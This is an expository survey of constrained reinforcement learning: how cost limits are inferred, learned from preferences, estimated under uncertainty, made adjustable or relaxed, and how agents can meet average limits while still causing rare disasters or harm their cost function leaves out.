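Inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for constraints that would explain an expert's demonstrations. Take the two routes again, and an expert who drives fast on 44% of trips. A cost of 1 per collision with a limit of 0.10 explains this behaviour. So does a cost of 2 per collision with a limit of 0.20, or a cost of 1 per fast trip, crash or no crash, with a limit of 0.44. In general, for any k > 0 and any b, the pair

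c′ = k · c + b  and  d′ = k · d + b/(1 − γ)

allows exactly the same policies as c and d. No amount of behaviour in that environment can favour one pair over the other.

The choice between limiting collisions and limiting fast trips starts to matter when conditions change. If better brakes cut the fast route's collision probability from 0.20 to 0.12, the limit on collisions allows fast driving on 80% of trips, while the limit on fast trips still allows it on only 44%.

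An expert who always drives fast reveals even less, because the limit could be 0.20 or 0.50, or there could be no limit. One visit to a dangerous state also doesn't show that the expert thinks it harmless. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a limit above zero on expected cost permits states with very high cost as long as the agent seldom reaches them.

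### Learning the constraint from preferences

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* asks for judgements instead of demonstrations. Its method, PbCRL, uses the freedom just described to fix the threshold at zero and learns only a cost function to go with it. An annotator compares two trajectories, which are records of what the agent did, and says which is safer and whether each is acceptable. Writing Ĉ(τ) for the learned total cost of trajectory τ, training makes these answers as likely as possible under

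P(τ₁ safer than τ₂) = σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁))  and  P(τ acceptable) = σ(−Ĉ(τ)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. The second compares the trajectory with an imaginary one exactly at the threshold.

These answers show how the trajectories rank and which side of the threshold each one falls on. But a CMDP limits the average cost, which also depends on how far each trajectory is from the threshold. Suppose the true limit is two objects knocked over per shift, and a robot knocks over one object in each of nine shifts and 21 in the tenth. Its average is three, so it breaks the limit. A learned cost of −1 for each good shift and +5 for the bad one matches every comparison and label, but its average is −0.4, so the robot passes.

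The paper argues that such lopsided costs are typical, because one accident tends to lead to others, and that the standard model underestimates them. PbCRL therefore adds a dead zone δ. For a trajectory that the annotator rejects, training uses σ(Ĉ(τ) − δ) as the probability of rejection. With δ = 1, a rejected trajectory with a learned cost of 1 is given a 50% probability of rejection instead of 73%, so training raises its cost further. The paper proves that, from the same starting point, training with the dead zone always gives unacceptable trajectories higher costs than training with the standard loss. The proof assumes that each trajectory's cost can change independently, although changing one of a network's outputs also changes others, and it does not establish how large δ should be.

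During policy training, PbCRL collects more labels and adjusts δ to bring the predicted share of unacceptable trajectories closer to the labelled share. In the example with ten shifts, both shares are already one in ten, so this adjustment would not correct the error. The loss also has a term that favours variation in the learned cost, because a nearly flat cost gives the policy little to learn from. Removing this term in the Goal task lowered the final return from 23.4 to 20.7.

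In the robot tests, the annotator was a program with access to the true cost and threshold. It answered 20,000 queries per task, 18,000 of them before policy training began. The trajectories for those early queries came from an agent trained on the true cost, which would not be available if the constraint were unknown. The table gives the mean return over five seeds, with the mean true cost in brackets. PPO-BT uses the standard Bradley–Terry cost, and RLSF learns a cost of either 0 or 1 for each step.

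| Task | Limit | True cost known | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 (4.8) | 2,367 (4.7) | 2,494 (5.6) | 2,084 (3.3) |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 (4.9) | 2,659 (4.6) | 2,807 (4.9) | 2,415 (3.7) |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 (5.0) | 5,247 (4.9) | 5,948 (5.9) | 4,816 (4.1) |
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 (20.7) | 23.4 (18.5) | 24.3 (27.0) | 5.8 (8.2) |
| Push | 35 | 4.8 (36.2) | 3.2 (34.9) | 4.1 (41.9) | 1.1 (20.1) |
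| Button | 40 | 9.0 (38.3) | 8.7 (37.5) | 9.0 (50.8) | −2.0 (4.3) |

PbCRL's mean cost is within the limit in all six tasks, while PPO-BT's exceeds it in all but Walker2d, where PPO-BT gets a higher return than PbCRL. RLSF overestimates the danger and loses most of the return in navigation.

The result depends on details that a designer would find hard to check without the true cost. In Goal, a dead zone of 0.1 led to a true cost of 27.5, and a dead zone of 2 led to 16.5. Without the extra labels during policy training, the cost rose to 22.7 in Goal and 37.5 in Push, both over the limit. When the experimenters corrupted some of the preference labels, a noise level of 10% more than doubled the distance between the learned and true cost distributions in Goal. At 30%, PbCRL was slightly worse than PPO-BT.

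When the paper set a limit of 20 for every task, returns fell to near zero on two of them. PbCRL's return dropped from 3.2 to 1.8 on Push and from 8.7 to 1.8 on Button. The agent that knew the true cost fell almost as far, to 1.8 and 2.6, so most of the loss came from the limit itself, and inferring it more accurately from the labels would have recovered little of the return. PbCRL was still safer than PPO-BT, with costs of 20.7 and 19.1 compared with 28.2 and 25.7.

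Annotators adjust this kind of limit, and the agent's reward does not affect it. Once the cost model is in place, the agent must meet the inferred limit like any other. The greater danger is that the inferred limit does not match the true one. In Button, PPO-BT's average learned cost was −0.5, within the learned limit of zero, while its true cost was 50.8, above the true limit of 40.

### Estimating an uncertain threshold from samples

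Some thresholds are real quantities that people can only measure with noise, such as the tolerable dose of a new drug. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) uses this example to motivate a CMDP with unknown thresholds. After each action, the agent observes a reward, a value of the constrained quantity and a noisy sample of the threshold. The constraints are floors, V(π) ≥ α, where V is the expected total of a desirable quantity over an episode of H steps.

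The agent estimates the threshold for each state, action and step by averaging recent samples. Its window covers a fixed fraction f of all episodes so far, so it grows over time but still drops the oldest data when f is below 1. With N samples in the window, the margin of error is

ζ = min{H, 2H · √(ln(mSAHT/q)/N)},

where m, S and A are the numbers of constraints, states and actions, T is the number of episodes, and q is the chance that any estimate misses by more than its margin. If α̂ is the estimate, the pessimistic threshold is α̂ + ζ and the optimistic threshold is α̂ − ζ. For a cost limit the signs are reversed, and the pessimistic limit is the lower one.

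These margins shrink slowly. With one constraint, 20 states, five actions, ten steps, 10,000 episodes and q = 5%, the margin stays at its maximum of 10 until the agent has 77 samples. Reducing it to 1 takes about 7,600 samples. Because the agent takes only one action at each step, 10,000 episodes can provide 7,600 samples for at most one state-action pair at each step.

The algorithm, SPOT, uses either the pessimistic or the optimistic threshold in a Lagrangian method. Zuo and He measure its performance by two sums over the T episodes:

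reward regret = Σₜ [R(π\*) − R(πₜ)]

constraint violation = Σₜ [α − V(πₜ)], for the worst constraint.

They prove that, with high probability, both sums grow no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. From 100 to 10,000 episodes, the bound on total violation grows about tenfold, while the bound on the average per episode shrinks about tenfold. Methods that are given the threshold in advance have guarantees of the same order. However, a very safe episode can offset an unsafe one in the violation sum.

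Pessimism lowers reward. One term in its bound on lost reward contains the factor √(SA/f), which is 10 in the example when the agent keeps its whole history. The corresponding optimistic term lacks this factor. The bounds on violation are of the same order in both settings, and with several constraints the pessimistic bound is not necessarily smaller. The argument that pessimism is safer therefore depends more on its stricter target than on these bounds. A designer can also choose a weighted average of the two thresholds.

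The theory assumes that some policy exceeds the chosen threshold. This assumption fails for the pessimistic threshold early in training, because a margin of H puts that threshold at or above the highest total any policy can reach. The theorem also compares the estimator with a single value of α, although Zuo and He want to cover thresholds that drift over time.

Here the working limit changes with the evidence. Under the pessimistic setting, it is at least as strict as the true limit with high probability and relaxes towards it as samples arrive, so it still constrains the agent. Under the optimistic setting, uncertainty loosens the working limit, and the agent may exceed the true one until it has learned more. Zuo and He recommend the optimistic setting only where some risk is acceptable, as in loosely constrained resource allocation. Both settings require a source of samples, which a car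 on an unfamiliar road, another of their examples, lacks because it receives no readings of the acceptable collision risk.

### One policy for any threshold

A delivery company may want a strict limit when the office is full and a looser one at night. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a single policy π(a | s, d) that takes the cost limit d as an input alongside the state. The operator can then change the limit without retraining.

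Their method, CCPO, collects experience at only a few limits and has to fill in the rest. It first learns action values for return and cost in the form

Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d),

where ψ is a list of features of the situation and z(d) a list of weights that depends only on the limit. If z changes smoothly with d, values learned at a few limits also give estimates for those in between. CCPO then computes an improved policy for each sampled limit, in proportion to

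π(a | s, d) · exp((Q_R(s, a | d) − λ · Q_C(s, a | d))/η).

Solving a small convex optimisation problem gives the multiplier λ and the temperature η for that limit. Finally, one network learns to imitate all these improved policies.

Yao and colleagues collected experience at limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested every multiple of five from 10 to 70. The next table gives the mean return for the ten limits not used for collecting experience, with the mean excess over the limit in brackets. Episodes within the limit count as zero excess. Two of the three rival methods blend the actions of separately trained policies, and the third adds the limit to the state of an ordinary Lagrangian agent.

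| Task | CCPO | Blended PPO | Blended TRPO | Limit added to state (SAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 699 (0.8) | 668 (3.4) | 699 (5.6) | 767 (6.3) |
| Car-Circle | 402 (1.5) | 438 (11.1) | 461 (9.1) | 331 (12.7) |
| Drone-Circle | 626 (0.5) | 343 (0.2) | 292 (7.2) | 699 (15.0) |
| Drone-Run | 456 (0.3) | 387 (11.2) | 464 (60.4) | 355 (10.0) |
| Ant-Run | 660 (3.3) | 620 (6.7) | 605 (0.03) | 626 (7.8) |

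CCPO has the smallest excess in three of the five tasks. In Drone-Circle, blended PPO is slightly safer than CCPO but earns little more than half its return. In Ant-Run, blended TRPO almost never exceeds the limit and earns 8% less than CCPO. Yao and colleagues rank the safer method first, so blended TRPO wins that task by their rule. They also trained blended TRPO with six limits instead of three, but in a comparison that leaves out Ant-Run, its excess still averaged 12.5 over all tested limits, against 0.7 for CCPO.

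Blending actions is a weak way to combine policies, because averaging two steering commands may produce a manoeuvre that neither policy would make. For a limit of 30, an operator could instead toss a coin before each episode to choose between the policies trained at 20 and 40. If both meet their own limits, the theory of mixed policies guarantees an average cost of at most 30. CCPO has an advantage when the operator wants the same limit to apply in every episode, or wants a limit below 20, which tossing a coin between these policies can't guarantee.

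CCPO's guarantee bounds the excess at unseen limits, and the bound tightens as the number of training limits grows. It assumes that the values split into ψ and z as above and that z is close to a polynomial in d, but a designer can't confirm either assumption before training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) similarly separates the environment's dynamics from rewards and costs so that an agent can adapt quickly to a new cost function.

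With CCPO, whoever controls the input can change the limit. The objection therefore applies to operators, who can quickly switch to a looser setting when they are behind schedule. They couldn't do this with a policy trained only at a limit of 20, but a policy trained on limits up to 60 already contains the riskier behaviour. However, the agent itself can't change the setting if the input is outside its control, and operators can tighten the limit just as quickly, which is valuable after an accident. The company can also lock the range and log every change. None of these controls makes the policy accurate at the chosen setting, and an average excess of 3.3 is much more serious when the limit is 10 than when it is 70.

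### Relaxing a limit that costs too much

The remaining approach lets return move the limit, at a price. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, start from a nominal limit and add a relaxation u ≥ 0, for which the designer sets a cost h(u). Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, carry the idea over to CMDPs. For a cost limit d, the problem becomes

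maximise R(π) − h(u) subject to C(π) ≤ d + u.

The limit relaxes until one more unit of relaxation would add as much to h as it adds to the best return. Since the Lagrange multiplier measures that gain in return, the rule is

h′(u\*) = λ\*(d + u\*),

where λ\*(d + u\*) is the multiplier at the relaxed limit. With a quadratic price h(u) = βu²/2, this gives u\* = λ\*/β, a form that *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) also uses. A limit that barely affects return hardly moves, and one that is expensive to meet moves further.

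On the two routes, the multiplier is 22.2 wherever the agent has to mix them. Here is what the rule does to the original collision limit of 0.10, and to a limit of 0.01, which no policy can meet:

| Nominal limit | β | Relaxed limit | Share of fast trips | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10,000 | 0.102 | 46% | 7.8 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.122 | 57% | 8.3 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.200 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.020 | 0% | 6 |
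| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 7% | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.200 | 100% | 10 |

When the penalty for relaxation is high, the impossible limit moves only to the collision rate of the safest policy, but when the penalty is low, both limits end at 0.20, the collision rate of an agent with no limit.

The algorithm adjusts the relaxation u during training, alongside the usual updates of policy and multiplier, raising u while the multiplier exceeds h′(u) and lowering it otherwise. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro prove that the shortfall in R − h and the constraint violation, averaged over T updates, both shrink in proportion to 1/√T. A second algorithm has a guarantee for the latest policy as well as for the average. Both guarantees measure violation against the relaxed limit, so they do not show that the agent will come close to the nominal limit.

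In one test, a robot had to spend minimum amounts of time in two areas and as much time as possible in a third. The experimenters deliberately set minimums that no policy could meet. An ordinary method never monitored the third area, while the resilient method relaxed the minimums and divided its time among all three. In a similar problem with three locations, the resilient method relaxed one minimum more than the other because the first was harder to meet.

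The difficulty of meeting a limit is a questionable reason to relax it when the limit protects people. Hounie and colleagues trained one image classifier on data from many clients, under a limit on how far each client's error could exceed the average. Clients with many examples of rare classes were the hardest to serve, and their limits relaxed most. In comparisons between clients of equal rank under the fixed and relaxed limits, 77% to 94% had higher accuracy with relaxation, but the gains were at most 4.8 percentage points and the largest loss was 23.3. If the limit is meant to protect the people the system serves worst, this rule tends to weaken it for them. However, some clients had larger violations on new data under the fixed limit than under the relaxed one, because meeting a strict limit on the training data did not always carry over. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies the same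 rule to limits on individual examples in language-model training, and again relaxes limits more where they are harder to enforce.

The objection that an adjustable limit no longer binds is strongest here, because a higher task reward can loosen the limit. If deliveries became twice as valuable and the agent still mixed the two routes, the multiplier would double, and with a quadratic penalty on relaxation, so would the relaxation. The designer also has to set this penalty, h. Hounie and colleagues show that when h is linear, the method is equivalent to a fixed penalty on the cost as long as the cost is at or above the nominal limit. An infinite h restores the hard limit whenever some policy can meet it.

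One argument for the rule is that some compromise is necessary when no policy meets the nominal limit, and an ordinary multiplier would keep rising without producing one. The penalty for relaxing the limit at least determines beforehand how the agent should compromise, and if the penalty is quadratic, each further step adds more than the last. A designer can restore a firm ceiling by capping the relaxation. With a nominal limit of 0.10 and a cap of 0.03, no reward could justify a collision rate above 0.13. If no policy could meet even 0.13, the problem would again have no solution, and the agent would need a separate instruction, such as staying parked.

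## How can an agent meet its threshold and still cause harm?

A policy can meet its cost limit in its own training environment and still do serious damage. The limit usually applies to the average of a cost function over many episodes. It does not control how the cost is distributed across episodes, starting points or robots, and it does not cover any harm that the cost function leaves out.

### Rare disasters

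Suppose the limit on average cost is 25 per episode. One agent has a cost of 15 in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 1,000 in the other. It meets the limit with an average of 24.85, although its worst 5% of episodes average 212. Another agent has a cost of 26 in every episode. It never has a disaster, but it exceeds the limit, so a Lagrange multiplier would rise for this agent and not for the first. *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization* (2023) describes the same bias in training, where methods that improve a policy in small steps favour a lower average cost with high variance over a slightly higher average with much less variance.

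Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten most costly ones. In three of their navigation results, the mean cost was within the limit but the worst tenth was far above it:

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
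| Goal | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Push | SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| Push | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |

OQ-SAC, the paper's own variant, penalises the average of the worst quarter of predicted costs. On the Push task, the worst ten of its 100 episodes account for practically all of its cost. But these agents achieved very little, and the agents that did well on the Goal task, with returns of about 25, had mean costs of about 50, which broke even the average limit. The experiment therefore shows that a mean can hide a dangerous tail, but it doesn't show this for an agent that does its task well.

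When costs cannot be negative, a limit on the average cost also loosely limits how high the average can be in the worst episodes. The worst tenth of episodes cannot average more than ten times the overall mean, so a limit of 25 caps their average at 250. The same limit caps the average of the worst hundredth at 2,500.

### Limits on the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. A common way to compute it is

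CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α.

The best ν is the cost at which the worst fraction α of episodes begins. In the example, with α = 0.05, ν is 15 and the average excess over 15 is 9.85, so CVaR is 15 + 9.85/0.05 = 212. The designer can require CVaR_α(C) ≤ d instead of C(π) ≤ d. This constraint still does not cap the cost of any single episode. With α = 0.1 and a limit of 25, one episode in a hundred can have a cost of 250 if the others have zero cost.

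A tail is harder to estimate than a mean because few episodes fall in it, so some methods fit a bell curve to the costs instead. For the agent with one disaster in a hundred, a bell curve with the right mean and variance gives an average of 286 for the worst 1% of episodes, but the true average is 1,000. Tetteh and Fleming tested a method that uses this approximation on four running tasks, with three training runs on each. It kept the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within 25 in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, though its return on Ant was −683. On Hopper, the worst tenth averaged 180.

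Earlier results were more encouraging. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that two methods with CVaR limits had fewer violations than methods with average limits. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests on HalfCheetah, the worst-tenth figure was 597 for the ordinary Lagrangian version of SAC and zero for OQ-SAC, which had a return of 2,868. But a variant of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean also reached zero, with a return of 2,948 after twice as much training, so the tail penalty was not necessary there.

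A simpler remedy is to train with a stricter average limit. By the ceiling above, an average of 2.5 would guarantee a worst tenth within 25. Tetteh and Fleming tried training limits of 10 and 5. The Lagrangian version of SAC then had a worst tenth of zero on both HalfCheetah, with a return of 1,693, and Hopper, with a return of 1,000. The PPO version succeeded on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah. They ran each setting only once, so the results show that a margin can work, but not how reliably.

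None of these remedies worked in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming made 38 runs with stronger constraints on the Goal and Button tasks. Some raised the multiplier in response to the worst recent episodes, and others predicted the spread of future costs, tracked the remaining budget or told the agent to ignore reward in states that looked unsafe. On the Goal task, stronger pressure on cost drove return towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. A robot that stayed still would presumably meet the limit, so the limit is probably feasible but hard to learn to meet. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control its tail only if it can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. All of OQ-SAC's test episodes on HalfCheetah were safe, with a median return of 2,931, but only 7% were safe on the Button task. However, at least one method controlled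 the tail on each running task and none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the pattern.

### Limits on the probability of failure

A chance constraint limits how often the agent fails. Two common forms are

P(C > d) ≤ δ  and  P(the agent enters an unsafe state at any step) ≤ δ.

The agent with one disaster in a hundred satisfies the chance constraint at δ = 0.05, and would still satisfy it if the disaster caused a loss of a million. Unlike CVaR, the chance constraint doesn't account for how bad the failures are.

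The second form is hard to train on directly, because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is not a sum over time steps. As Wachi and colleagues explain, researchers often replace it with the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at least as large. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the cost function. An episode has T + 1 steps, and each step costs

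1 − δ/(T + 1) if it is unsafe, and −δ/(T + 1) if it is safe.

Over the episode, the per-step terms add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the average total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of at least one unsafe step. Discounting weakens the guarantee by an amount roughly proportional to δT(1 − γ).

Counting every unsafe step toward a limit on the probability of failure can make an agent too cautious. If a robot that falls into a ditch stays there for 50 steps, each fall counts 50 times, and a nominal 1% limit allows falls in only 0.02% of episodes. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that constraining the probability of failure directly gives a better trade-off between return and safety, and supports this with simulations.

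A threshold on the probability of being safe, averaged over time steps, is too weak to ensure that an agent stays safe for a whole episode. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses such an average to make training possible, and acknowledges that meeting the threshold is necessary but not sufficient for safety. If a robot has an independent 99% chance of being safe at each of 100 steps, its average is 99%, but it completes only 37% of episodes without an unsafe step.

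### Safe from one starting point, unsafe from another

An agent's behaviour can vary with its starting position as well as with chance within an episode. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum under a cost limit of 40. The simulation was deterministic. CPO and a Lagrangian agent met the limit on average by putting the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others. Some of their episodes resembled those of an agent with no limit.

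A state-wise constraint rules this out by applying the limit to every starting state s separately:

E[total cost | the episode starts in s] ≤ d, for every s from which some policy can meet it.

The last condition is needed because in some states no policy can prevent harm. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so it cannot stop before an obstacle 30 metres ahead.

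Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, use a neural network to give each state its own multiplier λ(s). In theory, λ(s) is zero where the limit does not bind, positive and finite where it does, and grows without bound in hopeless states. They tested their method, FAC, in two Safety Gym tasks where at most 10% of steps could be unsafe:

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Unsafe steps | Episodes over the limit |
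|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 of 100 |
| Button | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 of 100 |
| Button | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 of 100 |
| Button | FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Goal | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 of 100 |
| Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 of 100 |
| Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 of 100 |
| Goal | FAC | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 of 100 |

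In the Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian met the 10% limit on average but exceeded it in almost half its episodes. FAC exceeded it in only 8 episodes but got about a third less reward. FAC may have exceeded the limit less often partly because its average was lower, at about 6%. Training PPO-Lagrangian with a 6% limit would make the comparison fairer.

According to one theorem in the paper, the state-wise limit never lowers the best return, under strong assumptions about convexity. According to another, if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the state-wise limit also meets the average one, so the stricter state-wise limit cannot raise the best return. When both theorems apply, the best return is therefore the same under either limit. In the experiments, however, the state-wise limit lowered the return.

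A state-wise limit on expected cost also applies to an average, taken over the episodes that begin in the same state. If every episode starts from the same place, the agent with one disaster in a hundred episodes passes. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead requires safety at every step, so the discounted number of future violations must be zero. In practice it allows 0.1, because zero made policies too cautious. With its discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen about 230 steps ahead is within this tolerance, although the agent will exceed the tolerance as the violation gets closer.

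Multiplier networks are also unstable. When the multiplier overshoots in one state, the network raises it in neighbouring states too, including safe ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose adding a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, and training the network towards a calculated target for each state. Over eight tasks, with five runs each, their method had a better combination of return and cost than the older methods.

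The same problem arises with language models, where each prompt is a starting point. *Safe RLHF* (2023) limits the average harm of a model's responses because it is hard to guarantee that every response is safe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) found that this lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. Under the average limit, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe late in training, compared with a few when the limit applied to each response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the average limit, arguing that a limit on every response makes training brittle because the worst violation dominates it.

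### Spending the whole allowance

Agents often incur as much cost as the limit allows. By complementary slackness, whenever a limit reduces the best return, the optimal policy's expected cost equals the limit. Ma and colleagues plotted the predicted costs of a batch of states during training in the Button task. For the Lagrangian agent, the distribution peaked at about the limit and was roughly symmetric, so about half the states had predicted costs above it.

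An agent can use much more of its cost limit for little extra return. In Spoor and colleagues' circle task, an agent that used almost the whole limit earned only about 2% more than one that used a fifth of it. Under the constrained objective, the first agent is still better. Two policies that earn the same return rank equally, even if one has a cost of 0 and the other a cost of 25.

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues) proves a related result for a method that penalises only the episodes that go over the limit. At the same penalty weight, this method breaks the limit no more often than a Lagrangian method, which penalises every unit of cost, but its average cost among episodes within the limit is at least as high. Because it doesn't penalise cost below the limit, the agent has no incentive to reduce cost there.

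One remedy is to keep a small price on cost below the limit:

maximise R(π) − w · C(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

For the office robot with a limit of two knocks, any penalty w between 1 and 3 per knock makes steady driving the best choice. The robot then makes nine deliveries with one knock instead of ten with two. But the designer again has to decide how many deliveries avoiding a knock is worth. Lowering the limit d also reduces the harm, but the agent will then cause as much harm as the new limit allows.

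### Carrying the remaining budget

Like Tercan and Prabhu, who added a driver's remaining toll money to the state, Sootla and colleagues add the remaining cost budget z. Without discounting,

z₀ = d  and  zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ.

The agent receives its ordinary reward while z is at least zero, and a large fixed penalty instead at every step where z is below zero. If the penalty is infinite, the optimal policy stays within the limit with probability 1, provided that any policy can.

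In a pendulum task with a limit of 30, agents whose state included a budget stayed within the limit in all 100 test episodes for each of five training seeds, while CPO and the Lagrangian agents sometimes exceeded it. In Safety Gym, the budget agents still exceeded the limit in a few episodes and had poor returns in a few others because they put safety first. A CVaR limit intended to approximate certain compliance failed in a robot-arm task and left many outliers elsewhere.

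The method does not stop violations during training, and each extra constraint would add another variable to the state. Once the budget is gone, the agent also receives the same fixed penalty at every remaining step whether or not it does more damage, so it has no reason to limit the harm. The penalties that Jiang and colleagues use avoid this problem because they keep growing with the cost.

Tracking the budget can also make an agent use more of it. When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the state in the double-pendulum task, the agent left much of the budget unused and performed worse.

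Guaranteeing that every run stays within a limit can reduce an agent's reward. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, one route earns a reward of 3 at a cost of 3, and two others earn 8 at a cost of 5. If the cost limit of 4 applies to every run, the agent must always take the first route and earns 3. If the limit applies only to the average, the agent can take one of the other routes half the time and earn 5.5 on average, but half its runs then exceed 4. Such guarantees are also hard to establish. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites hardness results for limits that must hold at every step with probability 1. It also describes a method for learning the smallest budget that an agent can guarantee. The method must assume a known minimum probability for every possible outcome, because otherwise no amount of sampling can rule out a disaster that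 has not happened yet.

Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, carry the budget through a search instead. Their planner simulates many possible futures before each action. For every situation in its search tree, it estimates the whole curve of returns available at different expected costs. It then finds the two points on the curve with costs just below and just above its allowance Δ, and takes the costlier option with probability

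(Δ − c_low)/(c_high − c_low).

If two routes have collision probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20, an agent with an average allowance of 0.10 can choose between them at random, with a 44% chance of taking the riskier one. After the draw, the allowance becomes 0.20 if the agent drew the riskier route, or 0.02 if it drew the safer one.

The planner also deducts risks from the allowance when no harm results. Suppose the allowance is 0.10 and the agent takes a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash that counts as 1. The gamble uses up the allowance even if the agent escapes. If the planner deducted only actual damage, the agent would still have 0.10 after each escape and could keep gambling. The Space Traders agent did not deduct risks this way. With a 12% limit on lost ships, a direct flight out would use 10 points, leaving a surviving ship an allowance of about 2.2% for the journey home, too little to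 fly direct every time.

If a feasible policy exists, Threshold UCT can bring the expected cost as close to the limit as desired, or below it, given enough simulation. Kurečka and colleagues tested it on grid worlds and on a model of Manhattan, where a vehicle receives a reward of 1 for each maintenance job and incurs a cost of 0.1 for each late one. In Manhattan, with 300 runs for each of 600 settings, average cost was within the limit in about 74% of settings, and all settings passed a test that allowed an extra 0.05. A Lagrangian planner met the limit more often but earned as little as a tenth of the reward because it refused almost every job, another case of paralysis. Threshold UCT needs a simulator, and it limits only expected cost. It solves the accounting problem, but it uses up the allowance by design and doesn't make disasters rarer.

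### Many robots and many shifts

A limit per robot and per shift does not limit the total. If each robot may knock over two objects per shift, fifty robots can all meet the limit and still knock over 25,000 objects in a year of 250 shifts. Risk also accumulates under a chance constraint. If shifts are independent, a 1% probability of failure per shift becomes a 63% probability of at least one failure in a hundred shifts.

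When harms add up, designers can set one limit for the whole fleet and period, then divide it among the robots and shifts. To keep the probability of any failure in a year below 1%, one robot working 250 shifts a year needs a limit of about 1 in 25,000 per shift. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 75,000 shifts without a failure. A yearly limit tracked across shifts is easier to enforce, but a robot that reaches it by June must stop for the rest of the year.

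Dividing a total limit among agents does not help when the harm arises only from their combined behaviour. One robot waiting beside a fire exit may leave enough room to pass, while two may block it. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) studies robots that cause little or no harm alone but have side effects together. A central monitor estimates the penalty for their joint behaviour, and an algorithm divides it among the robots based on what would have happened if each had acted differently. This method requires someone to measure the joint harm and a central system to observe all the robots.

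Agents may also coordinate to get around their individual limits. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists this among the risks that tests of single agents cannot predict, along with errors that spread from one agent to the next. If so, certifying that each robot stays within its own limit is weak evidence that the fleet as a whole is safe.

### Harm outside the cost function

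The agent's objective contains only the reward and the cost, so any other harm is free. Suppose the office robot can take three routes, and its cost function counts only knocked objects:

| Route | Deliveries | Objects knocked | People forced aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Lobby | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Basement | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Without a limit, the robot uses the storeroom and bothers nobody. With a limit of two knocks, it takes the lobby on half its shifts and forces an average of three people aside per shift. With a limit of zero, it always takes the lobby and forces six aside. Tightening the limit moves the harm from objects to people because the robot avoids the basement, where it would harm neither but make four fewer deliveries.

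The cost function can also leave out how serious a violation is. In the running tasks, each step over the speed limit adds 1 to the total cost, however fast the robot goes, so 25 steps at twice the limit count the same as 25 steps just above it. Since the reward is for moving forward, an agent allowed 25 steps over the limit has an incentive to take them at top speed.

These arguments are based on how the objective works. The closest experimental evidence in the work discussed so far comes from learned constraints, where an agent in the Button task met its learned limit but broke the true one. The learned cost was meant to capture that harm but measured it inaccurately, whereas in the lobby problem nobody tried to capture the harm.

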